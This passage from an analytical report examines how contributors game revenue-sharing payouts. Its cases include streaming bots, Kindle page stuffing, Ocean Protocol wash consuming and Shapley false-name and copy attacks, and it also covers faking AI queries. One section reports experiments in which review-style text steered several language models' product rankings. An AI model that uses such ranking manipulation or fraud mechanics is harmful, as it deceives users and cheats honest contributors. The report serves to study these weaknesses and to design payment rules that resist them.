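Stolen accounts are a bigger problem, and the user-centric rule makes some of them more valuable. Suppose a subscriber plays only ten tracks a month and an intruder adds ten more. The intruder's plays would earn 14 cents under the pro-rata rule but 3.50 under the user-centric rule, half of what the subscriber's fee contributes. Ten extra plays are also much harder to notice than 15,000.

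Free accounts raise a similar problem because advertisers provide the money. The owner of a bot on a free account pays no fee, so any income is profit if the service treats the bot's ad plays as genuine. Ghosh and colleagues left services with free accounts to future research.

This is a serious limitation for AI companies, because many of their users don't pay. When a company pays a blanket fee for its content, as Yahoo does for Scout, there may be no individual user fees to divide.

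### A defence of pro-rata

The economist Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, objects that Ghosh and colleagues put no limit on how much a bot can play. Real services remove accounts that behave too strangely. Yu therefore assumes that a fake account can play at most λ₀ tracks a month without detection, while the average real subscriber plays λ. No artist gains from buying fake accounts if

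λ₀ ≤ λ × [ 1 + ξ / (1 − d) ], where ξ = (δ − β) / β

Here δ is the cost of a fake account as a multiple of the subscription fee, β is again the fraction of fees that the service shares out, and d is the smallest share of real plays that any artist has. On a large service d is practically zero. With a 70% share and a cost of 1.1 fees per account, the limit is

1 + (1.1 − 0.7) / 0.7 = 1.57 times average listening

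An account that plays an average amount of music draws 0.7 of a fee out of the pool. For an artist with hardly any listeners, an account that costs 1.1 fees therefore has to play 1.1 / 0.7 = 1.57 times the average amount to recover its cost.

Pro-rata can therefore be safe, but the condition is hard to meet. In the example, the service would have to catch every bot that plays more than 786 tracks a month, or 26 a day. At three minutes a track, that is about 80 minutes of music a day, which many real people listen to. Smith planned for about 19,000 plays a month per bot and still collected royalties for years.

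Yu also assumes that a fake account costs more than a normal subscription, which may not be true of family plans like Smith's. If an account cost half the average fee and its plays counted towards the same pool, the limit would fall to 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 times average listening. A bot could then profit while playing less music than the average subscriber, so its listening volume would be even less useful for detecting it.

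A service could counter this with identity checks, which make fake accounts more expensive. If the checks raised the cost of a fake account to three fees, the formula's limit would rise to 4.3 times average listening, and a bot would have to behave much more conspicuously to earn anything.

When λ₀ is above the limit, some artists in Yu's model cheat, starting with those who have the fewest real plays. Popular artists have less to gain because fake plays also reduce the value of their own real plays. With the costs above, an artist with half of all plays would start cheating only if bots could play more than 2.14 times the average.

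The total amount of fraud nevertheless stays finite, because every fake play makes the next one less valuable. Yu proves that the ratio of all plays to real plays can't exceed

V = (λ₀ − λ) / (ξ × λ)

Yu finds this reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on how much bots can play without being caught. If they can play twice the average, V is 1.75, so up to 43% of all plays could be fake. If they can play 15,000 tracks when the average is 500, V is about 51, so there could be roughly 50 fake plays for every real one. Services report far less fraud than this. Detection probably keeps most bots well below 15,000 plays, and the model leaves out other deterrents, such as the risk of prosecution.

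Yu also finds that fraud can raise the income of the lowest-paid artist, which makes the distribution fairer by one common standard. This result is harder to accept as a defence, because the lowest-paid artists in the model are the ones who cheat. By the same standard, Smith's fraud could count as an improvement because he had so few real listeners.

Yu's more practical suggestion is to mix the two rules, paying out a fraction α of the money pro-rata and the rest by the user-centric rule. The limit then becomes 1 + ξ / (α × (1 − d)) times average listening. If bots can play three times the average without detection, keeping the pro-rata share to at most 29% removes the incentive to cheat. If they can play 30 times the average, the pro-rata share can be at most 2%, so the service might as well use the user-centric rule alone.

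Whether Yu or Ghosh and colleagues are right therefore depends on how well a service can detect bots. A service that can catch any account that listens far more than average can keep pro-rata payouts, but one that can't needs to limit what each account can earn.

### SoundCloud's fan-powered royalties

On 1 April 2021, SoundCloud introduced a user-centric payout rule for independent artists who earn money directly through its service. SoundCloud's *Fan-powered Royalties* explains that payments depend on how much of a fan's listening time goes to an artist, which subscription the fan has and how many ads they have viewed. Music that SoundCloud distributes to Spotify and other services still earns money under those services' rules.

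SoundCloud says that bots have "little influence" under this system. The math supports that claim for paid accounts. But because the system also includes advertising income, a bot on a free account could still earn something unless SoundCloud detects it.

Nobody has published a measurement of fraud on SoundCloud before and after the change. The summary of MIDiA Research's *Building a fan economy with Fan-Powered Royalties* asserts that the model catches bots and paid listeners, but the study compared artists' incomes under the two payout formulas. Of 118,000 artists, 56% earned more than they would have under pro-rata, according to Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric*.

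The same article describes a less favourable study by the German firm Pro Musik, covering 50,300 artists and 1.5 million listeners between May and October 2022. The study found that only 41.5% of the artists would earn more under the user-centric rule, and that about 39% would lose at least two-fifths of their income.

Another study, *Implementing a user-centric payment model in the music streaming market*, also estimated how the rule would redistribute income, using a simulation on 890 million plays by 154,505 listeners. These studies help explain why the rule hasn't spread further, since any change that costs many artists a large part of their income will meet resistance. They can't show whether the rule reduced cheating.

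There is some evidence that cheating continued. Billboard's *Fake Streams Aren't Slowing Down*, from late 2022, described fake plays on SoundCloud involving signed artists, some with successful singles. A Deezer executive had noticed something similar among artists with millions of real plays. These artists had little need for a few extra royalties. Fake plays can also make a song look popular and influence a service's recommendations, and a new payout formula does not remove those benefits.

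### Deezer's cap

Deezer's artist-centric model, developed with Universal Music Group, is a compromise that keeps the common pool but changes how much each play counts. It took effect in October 2023, starting in France. The formula counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each subscriber (Deezer, 2023).

A subscriber can keep listening past the cap, but each play then counts for less. If someone plays 2,000 tracks, each counts as half a play, and if they play 5,000, each counts as a fifth (Music Business Worldwide, *Deezer’s ‘artist-centric’ model now has a new ‘user-centric’ element*). Complete Music Update (2025) calls the cap a watered-down version of the user-centric system that Deezer had championed.

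In the example, the cap would reduce the income from the bot from 204 to

7,007 × 1,000 / 501,000 = 13.99

This removes 98% of the profit, but the bot still earns more than its fee of 10. Deezer says its average user plays 600 tracks a month, so a bot can count for at least 1.67 times as much as an average subscriber, slightly above the 1.57 in Yu's calculation. If Deezer's costs resemble those in the example, the cap would have to be somewhat lower to make every bot account unprofitable.

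A lower cap would affect more real listeners. Even a cap of 1,000 plays a month allows only about 33 a day, and Music Business Worldwide wondered whether this was already too strict for heavy listeners. The cap works best against the simplest kind of fraud. In *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025), Deezer's royalties director, Thibault Roucou, says it is very useful against bots that loop content endlessly, because nobody can redirect large sums with only one account. A fraudster with many accounts can keep each one to 1,000 plays a month.

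The model's other parts make this harder for small operations. Plays count double for artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. They count double again if the listener looked for the song. When Deezer (2023) launched the model, it said 97% of uploaders generated only 2% of plays, so most real plays probably go to artists who qualify for the first boost.

A fraudster with fewer than 500 accounts can't qualify. If Deezer applies the cap before the boost and all the real plays in the example count double, the bot's income falls to 7, and it loses money. But 500 accounts provide enough listeners for every invented artist. At 1,000 plays per account, the farm could lift 500 invented artists over the minimum, with each account playing each artist only twice. Smith had as many as 10,000 accounts. The second boost protects less, because a bot can search for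 a song as easily as a person can.

Deezer is the only one of these services with fraud figures from before and after its redesign. It found about 7% of plays fraudulent in 2022 and, as it reported in January 2026, 8% in 2025. This comparison can't show whether the new model reduced fraud, because Deezer's detection may have improved, AI music generators became widely available between those years, and fraud might have grown faster under the old formula. The figures also count plays, so they don't show how much the cap reduced what fraudulent plays earned.

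Comparing Deezer with services that kept the old formula wouldn't solve this problem. When the CNM (2023) tried to compare fraud on Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz, it found that their detection methods and definitions differed too much for it to explain the differences in their results.

### Spotify's minimum

Spotify kept pro-rata but, under a policy announced in late 2023, stopped paying recording royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past year. According to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*, the policy affects tens of millions of tracks that earn an average of $0.02 a month each. They account for about 0.5% of plays, or some $50 million of the $10 billion that Spotify paid out in 2024. This money now goes to the other tracks.

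Spotify mainly presents the minimum as a way to avoid tiny payments that often never reach the musician. But RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties* reported at the time that Spotify also expected the minimum to end one method of hiding fake plays. Rolling Stone India described this method as uploading a very large number of tracks and collecting a small amount from each.

The minimum would hardly have affected Smith's plan. His forecast works out to about 2,400 plays per song each year across 100,000 songs, more than twice the minimum. He could have spread those plays evenly over as many as 241,000 songs before any fell below it. At half a cent per play, the policy withholds less than $5 a year from each song that doesn't qualify.

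Yu argues that a minimum play count can even increase fraud. If cheats profit most by giving each track 1,500 plays, a minimum of 1,000 changes nothing. If they profit most at 900, they must either give up or buy another 100 plays per track, and they will buy them as long as the extra plays cost less than the royalties at stake. The total number of fake plays then rises, each real play is worth less, and in Yu's model every artist ends up worse off, including the cheats.

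The model treats each track as a separate artist, which makes this outcome more likely than it would be in practice. Someone with thousands of tracks can move existing plays to fewer tracks instead of buying more. This makes each of those tracks more conspicuous, which is probably the most that a low minimum can achieve. A much higher minimum might stop more fraud, but it would also take money from real musicians with small audiences. Yu doesn't analyse that case.

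No public measurement compares fraud before and after Spotify introduced its minimum, either. Mass uploading continues. In October 2026, Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million tracks it considers spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*. That figure doesn't show how many of the tracks had fake plays, or how many would have appeared without the minimum.

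The policy remains controversial for other reasons. Spotify has had to defend it against a report's criticism that it disadvantages smaller and emerging artists, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*.

### Kindle Unlimited's switch to pages

In 2015, Amazon changed the measure it used to pay authors in Kindle Unlimited, a service whose subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as many of the included books as they like. Amazon sets aside a fund for the authors. Until 2015, they received a flat fee for every reader, which rewarded very short books because a pamphlet earned as much as a novel.

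In June 2015, Amazon announced that it would pay for each page read instead. Honest writers of short books lost income, and cheats soon found a way to fake page reads, as described in *Authors lose out again in Amazon pay-per-page scam*. According to Techdirt's *Amazon Alters Publishing Rules To Deter Kindle Unlimited Scammers*, Amazon wasn't tracking how long readers spent on a page, so it couldn't tell whether anyone had read it.

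Cheats exploited Amazon's per-page payments by uploading books full of nonsense with a link on the first page. A reader who tapped the link jumped hundreds or thousands of pages ahead, and the author received credit for the pages in between (Boing Boing, 2016). Amazon paid for up to 3,000 pages per book, so at half a cent a page, one tap could earn $15, more than the $9.99 the subscriber paid for the month. Under a user-centric rule, the author could never have received more from that subscriber than the subscriber's contribution.

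Some cheats used click farms, where people or machines open books for money, to raise their titles in Amazon's rankings so that real readers would download them too. One such scheme could take an unknown book to first place in the paid chart, according to a report on publishing commentator Jane Friedman's site.

Amazon changed its publishing rules in April 2016, but a new form of padding called "book stuffing" followed. Authors filled out a new book with other material, often their older books, to increase the number of pages they could be paid for. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) reported that some of these authors made six figures a month from a shared fund of about $20 million a month. A few of them may therefore have taken a noticeable share of the fund.

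Amazon removed several of the best-known stuffers in 2018, but Gaughran, an author who followed the abuses closely and recorded them in *Kindle Unlimited*, considers its sanctions far from comprehensive. As with SoundCloud and Spotify, no public figures show whether total fraud rose or fell after the formula changed, though its form clearly shifted from books that were too short to books that were too long.

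Amazon still pays by the page. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* says that the company converts books to a standard page length and pays only for the first time a subscriber reads each page. An account therefore can't keep earning money by rereading a book, as Smith's bots could by replaying a song. But a cheat can still earn more from that account by adding pages or uploading another book, and generative AI has made both much easier than in 2015.

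## Can contributors fake or steer the use of their data in an AI system?

The equivalent of a fake stream in an AI service is a prompt that someone sends to call up their own material. A publisher that earns money whenever a chatbot uses its recipes could have a bot ask for them all day. Charging per crawl makes this harder, because the AI company largely decides when to fetch a page.

There is no well-known case of a contributor querying an AI service to increase its own payments. The concern is based on how the payment rules work and how people have manipulated streaming services.

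### Who pays for a fake question

The expected profit from one fake question is

profit = p × s × r − c

Here p is the chance that the answer uses the contributor's material, s is the contributor's share of the payment if the answer also draws on other sources, r is the amount the service pays out for the answer, and c is the cost of asking.

A fake stream always pays for the song it plays, but an AI search engine may answer a fake question by citing someone else's page. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from AI search engines. In the larger of their two datasets, Gemini cited about ten pages per answer and ChatGPT two, while 31% of ChatGPT's answers cited nothing. If ten pages split a payment equally and the publisher faking questions owns one of them, nine-tenths of the money from each fake question goes to other publishers.

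A cheat can improve these odds by asking about a topic that only its own pages cover. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four of the tools cited it within a week, although the researchers mostly failed with other topics.

Some services also tell publishers which questions lead to their pages. Ceramic, an AI search company, pays publishers each time their content appears in its results and shows them the top queries that led there, according to Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter*. Publishers can use that list to learn what readers want, but a dishonest publisher can also have a bot submit those queries to generate more payments.

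The cost of querying one's own data depends on how the service charges its users. If users pay for each query, a contributor who does this loses money. The payment service xpay lets publishers charge AI agents for each query, at $0.05 by default, and passes on 95% of the fee, according to xpay's *Pricing Guide*. A publisher that queried itself 1,000 times would pay $50 and get back $47.50, though it might still do this to look popular.

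Under a flat subscription, extra questions are free, so contributors could profit by asking fake questions that draw on their own pages. Suppose a chatbot costs 10 a month and its developer pays contributors 0.01 per use. If each fake question uses only the cheat's page, the cheat breaks even at 1,000 questions a month, or about 33 a day. A bot that asks one question a minute would earn 432 in 30 days. Even if the cheat's page split each payment equally with nine others, the bot would earn 43.20, more than four times the subscription price.

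Other services share out a percentage of their revenue. Perplexity passes on 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a subscription linked to its web browser, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity payment model offers publishers a cut for AI content usage*. Publishers can earn money from visits, appearances in search results and use by the browser's AI assistant. Suppose that another service passes on the same percentage in proportion to use, and that it has 1,000 subscribers who each pay 10 and ask 100 questions a month. A cheat who opened one more account and had a bot ask 3,000 questions would collect

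1,001 × 10 × 0.8 × 3,000 / 103,000 = 233.24

Queries to a free service cost almost nothing, so a contributor who fakes them profits from nearly any payment. If a free AI search engine divides 100,000 a month among 10 million uses, each fake use earns about 0.01.

### Limiting payouts to what each user paid

An AI company could adopt the user-centric rule from music streaming, dividing each user's payment only among the contributors whose material appeared in that user's answers. An account could then earn contributors no more than the part of its own fee that the company shares, however many questions it asked.

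The table applies this cap to the bot's 3,000 questions, assuming that they all lead to the cheat's page and that a free account brings in 0.02 of advertising revenue per question, of which the company again shares out 80%.

| How the bot gets access | Cheat pays | Collects from a common pool | Collects under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own subscription | 10 | 233 | 8 |
| A stolen subscription | 0 | 233 | 7.74 |
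| A free account with ads | 0 | 234 | 48 |

With its own subscription, the bot now loses 2 of the 10 it pays each month. It loses more if other publishers' pages appear in the same answers. With ten pages per answer, it would get back only 0.80. A bot on a music service doesn't have this problem because it can choose exactly which song to play.

Stolen accounts remain profitable, even when their activity looks normal, because someone else pays the fee. If a cheat asked 100 questions a month from each of 100 stolen accounts, as many as each owner asks, the cheat could still collect 400 under the cap. Charging per query has the same weakness. If the cheat used a stolen payment key, the victim would pay $0.05 for each query and the cheat would keep $0.0475.

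Free accounts are harder to fix. *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) treats users as the real buyers of content in its case for pay-per-use, and suggests that advertising could also fund the payments. But free users pay nothing, so a strict cap would give publishers nothing for honest free use either. If the company counts advertising revenue as the user's payment, both honest use and the bot's use earn money. The advertiser pays for ads that nobody sees when the bot is the user, and the company has to rely on traffic filters to catch it.

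### Getting AI search engines to cite a page

Instead of faking questions, a contributor can change its content so that an AI system uses it more often to answer real people's questions. Publishers already do this to attract readers, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO).

Payment per citation would make GEO much more attractive, because citations currently bring publishers few readers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited. If each visitor earned a publisher 2 cents from advertising, a citation would be worth 0.02 cents, and a payment of 1 cent per citation would be worth 50 times as much.

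Companies already sell GEO services. In *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, 古廿 (2026) reports that Chinese vendors promise brands a top-three place in chatbots' recommendations, at prices from 9.9 yuan to several thousand. 古廿 doubts these promises because a chatbot's answer can change with the model, the wording and the account. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a GEO network that already operates on the web.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well GEO works, partly because they test different things. An AI search engine first retrieves a list of pages, and then a language model writes an answer from some of them. Many experiments keep the list fixed and test only whether rewriting a page makes the model more likely to use it.

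Text written specifically to manipulate the model produces some of the largest effects. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes attempts to promote home and kitchen products in the rankings of four models. Review-style text put the chosen product first in 79% of attempts with GPT-4o, 83.5% with Gemini 2.5, 82% with Claude 4 and 78.5% with Grok-3. Unnatural strings of characters succeeded in only 30.5% to 34% of attempts, and people identified about 99% of them as manipulation. People rated the review-style text about as fluent as ordinary text, so a human check would probably miss much of it. All four models now have successors, which may respond differently.

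Ordinary rewriting seems to achieve much less. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested optimisation methods on question answering and product recommendation, with three subject areas for each. Most methods were largely ineffective, and moving a page higher in the list that the model reads worked significantly better. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same methods, since they were competing for the same places. If contributors are paid from a fixed pool, they could all spend money on optimisation and still receive roughly the same payments as before.

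Some rewriting is harmless. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain which sources the models favor, then rewrote pages to follow rules drawn from those explanations. The search engines used the rewritten pages more, and their answers stayed as useful. But the same techniques could reward invented sources and unsupported claims. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) acknowledges this risk, and its rewriting instructions forbid both.

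### What affects citations in practice

Chen and Koudas provide the best recent evidence from working search engines. They sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions every day for 90 days, covering US home internet and a smaller market for business software. Popular websites get more citations for many reasons, so the researchers compared pages within the same website. In the home internet data, this removed the apparent benefit of several practices that GEO consultants recommend:

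| Practice | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels (schema.org) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within a website was statistically significant. Well-cited websites simply use these features more often.

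Pages whose best paragraph matched a user's question more closely, by one standard deviation, had 15.5% more citations. Pages whose titles matched more closely by a similar amount had 14.1% more, except in ChatGPT, which rewrites users' questions into its own searches.

Even so, the properties of a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website. The set of pages that ChatGPT's own search retrieved explained 32%. Publishers can't see those searches, which change constantly. Two weeks after one measurement, only 40% of the variation in citations was still the same, and after ten weeks only 14% was. A contributor who found a way to get more citations would therefore have trouble keeping them.

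A good match mainly determined which questions a page appeared for, and had little effect on how often the engine chose it for each one. This suggests that a contributor who wants more citations has a reason to publish many pages, each written for a different question. Smith did something similar with songs, and text generators make it easy to produce the pages.

Chen and Koudas measured associations within websites, so other differences between the pages could explain some of them. They also used small, inexpensive models through the companies' APIs, and the full consumer products may behave differently.

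### Fans who rearrange playlists

People can also steer a system through the data it learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies how fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one of the artist's songs to playlists they control and coordinating where in each playlist they put it. A streaming service trains its recommender on such playlists, so the model learns which songs tend to go together.

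One strategy exploits the fact that most songs appear in very few playlists. Suppose a rare song appears in ten playlists, and the fans place their song directly after it in five of them. Their song then follows the rare song half the time in the training data. If they placed it after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists, five placements would make almost no difference. The other strategy targets cases where a small change in a song's score moves it into the list of recommendations, much like the last paid place under top-k compensation.

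The researchers tested both strategies on a recommender that a major streaming platform had released publicly. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data (fewer than 100 playlists in a collection of a million) could get their song recommended up to 40 times as often as songs that appeared about as frequently in training, according to the version reprinted in Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

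Recommendations of other songs changed little, and the fans' gains came at the expense of many different artists, so no single artist would have had much reason to complain. On a service that pays per play, the extra royalties would come from real people listening to recommended music, so a search for fake streams wouldn't find any.

The experiment shows that a small group can have a large effect on a real model, but it does not show that fans have done this on a live service. It is debatable whether this is cheating, since the fans may sincerely think the song belongs in their playlists. A contributor could use the same method purely for money by creating fake accounts and controlling their playlists.

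### Ocean Protocol's Data Farming

At least one programme rewarded data by its recorded use and had to deal with people faking that use. Ocean Protocol makes software for selling data with cryptocurrency. In June 2022 it started a programme called Data Farming, in which it gave out its own currency, OCEAN, to encourage people to publish, promote and buy data.

Ocean Protocol had expected cheating from the start. Its 2020 white paper proposed this tentative formula for someone who staked OCEAN on a dataset:

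reward score = log₁₀(stake + 1) × log₁₀(uses + 1)

Because of the logarithm, raising a dataset's uses from 9 to 99 only doubles its score, but the logarithm also favours people who spread fake uses across several datasets. Buying one dataset 99 times gives a second factor of 2, while spreading those 99 purchases evenly across 11 datasets gives each a factor of 1, for a total of 11. The white paper included a plan to adjust the formula weekly to steer it away from "gaming".

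A later guide, Ocean Protocol's *Quickstart*, describes a formula without the logarithm. Each dataset received a share of the rewards proportional to its "data consume volume", which was its price multiplied by its number of purchases. Holders who locked up OCEAN and assigned it to a dataset shared that dataset's reward.

Publishers could exploit this by buying their own data, which Ocean called "wash consuming". They were paying themselves, so they lost only the fees. With fees of 0.1%, for example, a publisher who bought 10,000 OCEAN worth of their own data would lose 10 OCEAN, and any reward above that would be profit.

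*Quickstart* included code for doing this. In the example, a publisher named Alice buys her own dataset three times at 100 OCEAN each, creating a volume of 300 OCEAN. A code comment notes that she doesn't need to download the data. The guide said the practice was unhealthy in the long term, but that sharing the method would "level the playing field" until fees made it unprofitable. Ocean planned to reach that point by the programme's 29th weekly round at the latest.

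The round began on 15 March 2023. According to Ocean Protocol's *Estimated APY vs Time*, wash consuming became unprofitable and purchase volume fell. Ocean Protocol's *Reward Schedule* shows that the programme's weekly budget rose at the same time, from a maximum of 100,000 OCEAN to 150,000. A larger budget should have attracted more purchases, so the drop suggests that a good part of the earlier volume was fake. Ocean's documentation doesn't estimate how much, and the programme was live and had no comparison group.

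Some traders of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, responded to similar incentives by selling NFTs to themselves. They did this to collect rewards worth more than the transaction fees, according to Dune's *NFT wash trading on Ethereum*. Most of the addresses involved lost money, but together they made a profit. Only a small percentage of users took part, but they often had a large effect on total trading volume.

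Ocean's later rules, described in Ocean Protocol's *Volume DF*, ranked datasets by volume and gave the most money to those at the top. They also doubled the weight of OCEAN that publishers assigned to their own data, which rewarded the people best placed to fake purchases. But a cap "to prevent wash consume" limited the rewards to

maximum reward = consume volume × multiplier

For most data the multiplier was 0.001, so 10,000 OCEAN of fake purchases could earn at most 10 OCEAN. Ocean based the multiplier on its fees. Its Ocean Protocol software charged a 0.1% community fee on some exchanges, which would use up the whole reward. Like the cap on each AI user's payout, this rule works without identifying which purchases are fake.

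It also left little money for ordinary data. An earlier version of Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* put the 2024 budget for this part of the programme at 112,500 OCEAN a week. To earn all of it, ordinary datasets would have needed sales of 112.5 million OCEAN a week. Predictoor feeds, which sold predictions of cryptocurrency prices, had a multiplier of 0.201 and would have needed only about 560,000. Ocean's guide recommended these feeds as "a good bet".

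According to Ocean Protocol's *Predictoor DF Overview*, a bot run by Ocean's programme bought equal amounts of each feed as part of a separate reward stream. Sales were therefore a poor guide to how much outside customers valued the predictions, even without cheating.

Ocean ended the volume-based rewards on 3 May 2024, and Ocean Protocol now lists no active reward streams.

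## What can a contributor gain by copying data or splitting it among false identities?

A contributor who fakes questions has to keep generating them for as long as the scheme runs. Under payment by influence, a contributor can instead cheat once, when submitting the data, by signing up under several names or submitting the same material several times, neither of which requires new data.

### Splitting data between several names

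Burnat and Davidson analysed a simple case in which contributors A and B each have data that is worthless alone, and the Shapley rule pays each of them half the money. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, the rule pays three equal shares and A collects two of them, or 2/3 of the money.

A contributor could split a set of translations in this way, since a model cannot learn to translate from the English half or the French half alone.

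If there are n essential contributors and one of them uses k names, that contributor's share rises from 1/n to k / (n + k − 1). The manipulation gain is therefore

gain = n × k / (n + k − 1)

A contributor using three names earns 1.5 times the honest payment when there are two contributors, 2.5 times when there are ten, and almost 3 times when there are a hundred. In a large scheme, the extra names barely reduce the payment to each name.

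Even with more contributors, a cost per account still limits how many accounts are worth using. Suppose 120,000 is at stake and each additional account costs 7,000 to set up.

| Names used by A | A's income with two contributors | Added by the last name | A's income with ten contributors | Added by the last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | | 12,000 | |
| 2 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 21,818 | 9,818 |
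| 3 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 8,182 |
| 4 | 96,000 | 6,000 | 36,923 | 6,923 |

In both cases A stops at three accounts, because a fourth would earn less than it costs. After paying 14,000 for the two extra accounts, A is 16,000 better off with two contributors and 4,000 better off with ten.

Burnat and Davidson also prove that no payment rule can be false-name-proof if it pays exact Shapley values to the names that sign up. Their example with A and B is enough to show this, because such a rule has to pay A 1/2 under one name but 1/3 for each of two names, or 2/3 in total. More accurate attribution can't solve this problem, since the values in the example are already exact. The developer has to either give up exact Shapley payments or calculate them for something other than names.

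### Shell companies

A contributor can also profit from splitting data when no part of it is essential. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, describe a "shell company attack", in which a data owner spreads its data over several subsidiaries. The attack works even if each new batch of data helps the model less than the one before.

Suppose the first batch of data raises a model's test score by 80 points, the second by 40, the third by 20 and the fourth by 10. Two owners, A and B, each have two batches. In the Shapley calculation, whoever joins first adds 120 points and whoever joins second adds 30, so each owner's value is the average, 75.

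If A puts its two batches into separate companies, there are three participants. B still adds 120 when it joins first and 30 when it joins last, but it can now also join between A's companies, when it adds 60. B's average falls to 70, and A's companies collect 80 between them, a manipulation gain of 1.07.

Lee and colleagues proved that an owner gains from such a split, on average, if

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

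where U(s) is the model's expected performance after training on s items from the same source. Economists call this condition prudence. With diminishing returns, it means that the benefit of new data falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the example. Machine learning models often behave this way.

Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for every item of data and paying each owner the total for its items, a method they call the Faithful Group Shapley Value. In the example, each batch is worth 37.5, so A receives 75 no matter how many companies it sets up. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their versions of the four standard Shapley properties and also keeps an owner's payment the same when other owners regroup their data.

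They tested the rule by further training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logos from each of four brands. They split Google's and Sprite's logos each into groups of 20 and 10. Under the Shapley royalty shares that Wang and colleagues had proposed for copyright owners, the split substantially raised both brands' totals. Google and Sprite even received larger shares than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the new rule, the split made little difference.

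The new rule takes a lot of computation. Even with the faster method that Lee and colleagues developed, the number of model evaluations grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, so a dataset of a million documents would need at least a million evaluations.

The developer also has to decide what counts as an item. Suppose that in Burnat and Davidson's example, A's data consists of two essential items and B's of one. The new rule would pay 1/3 for each item, so A would get 2/3 from the start. A could not earn more by using a second name, but could by cutting its data into more items. A contributor can also add items by copying them, and Lee and colleagues say that stopping both copying and shell companies remains an open problem.

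### How copies earn money

A scheme is easiest to exploit by copying when it pays the same amount for every work, because each copy the developer accepts earns as much as the original. If the scheme pays per retrieval instead, copying a page earns its owner more only when the search system returns both versions or finds the copy where it would have missed the original.

Influence functions can also reward copies. An item's score depends on its gradient, so identical copies get the same score. In a large dataset, one extra copy may change the model so little that the two copies together score nearly twice as much as the original did. But the second copy also helps the model fit the item more closely, which shrinks the gradient and could make the gain much smaller. Under the top-k payments that Deng and colleagues simulated, two copies of an influential song could still take two paid places.

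When payments are based on Shapley values, a seller can earn more by copying data, even if the copy doesn't improve the model. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, consider two sellers with identical data, who each receive half of the money. If one of them submits the data again under another name, each of the three identical datasets earns a third, and the copier's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

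The same thing happens in the earlier example with a news agency (A), a website that republishes its stories (B) and an archive of court records (C). The table shows how the Shapley rule divides the pool of 1,000 if B registers the stories more than once.

| Times B registers the stories | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 325 |
| 3 | 165 | 495 | 340 |

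A, which wrote the stories, loses money to both B and C. C gains because its court records add more to a model that already has the news, and C more often joins after a copy of the news when the calculation includes more copies. C therefore has no financial reason to report B.

As B adds more copies, its payment approaches 600, the value of the news stories on their own. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. When data has diminishing returns, another copy never lowers the copier's total Shapley payment, and each new copy adds no more than the one before. The total approaches the value of the copier's data alone.

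### Payment rules that discourage copying

Agarwal and colleagues designed a data market that penalises similarity. Buyers pay for better predictions, and the market divides the money among sellers according to

payment(i) = Shapley(i) × exp(−λ × Σ similarity(i, j))

The sum runs over all the other datasets on sale, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. With λ set to about 0.69, as in the proof, each identical dataset on the market halves the payment.

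With a pool of 1,000 and two sellers of identical data, each seller would receive 250 instead of 500. If one of them added a copy, its total would fall by 83, to 167, so copying would no longer pay. But the other seller's payment would fall by 167, to 83, and a company might accept the smaller loss to drive a rival out of the market. The rule also underpays honest sellers with similar data, and in this example it leaves at least half of the money undistributed.

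Agarwal and colleagues proved that a market with anonymous sellers must leave some money undistributed to make copying unprofitable. If three anonymous sellers offer identical data, the market has to treat them alike, so paying out everything gives each a third, and a person behind two of the names gets two-thirds.

Later proposals change how the market measures value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) uses new ways to value a group's data instead of a similarity penalty. Its market also never gives participants the data, so nobody can resell it. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) uses a method from causal statistics that values data by modelling an intervention. Lee and colleagues point out that such a measure isn't always available.

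### Why Banzhaf values resist copying and splitting

The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, is close to the Shapley value but weights groups differently:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

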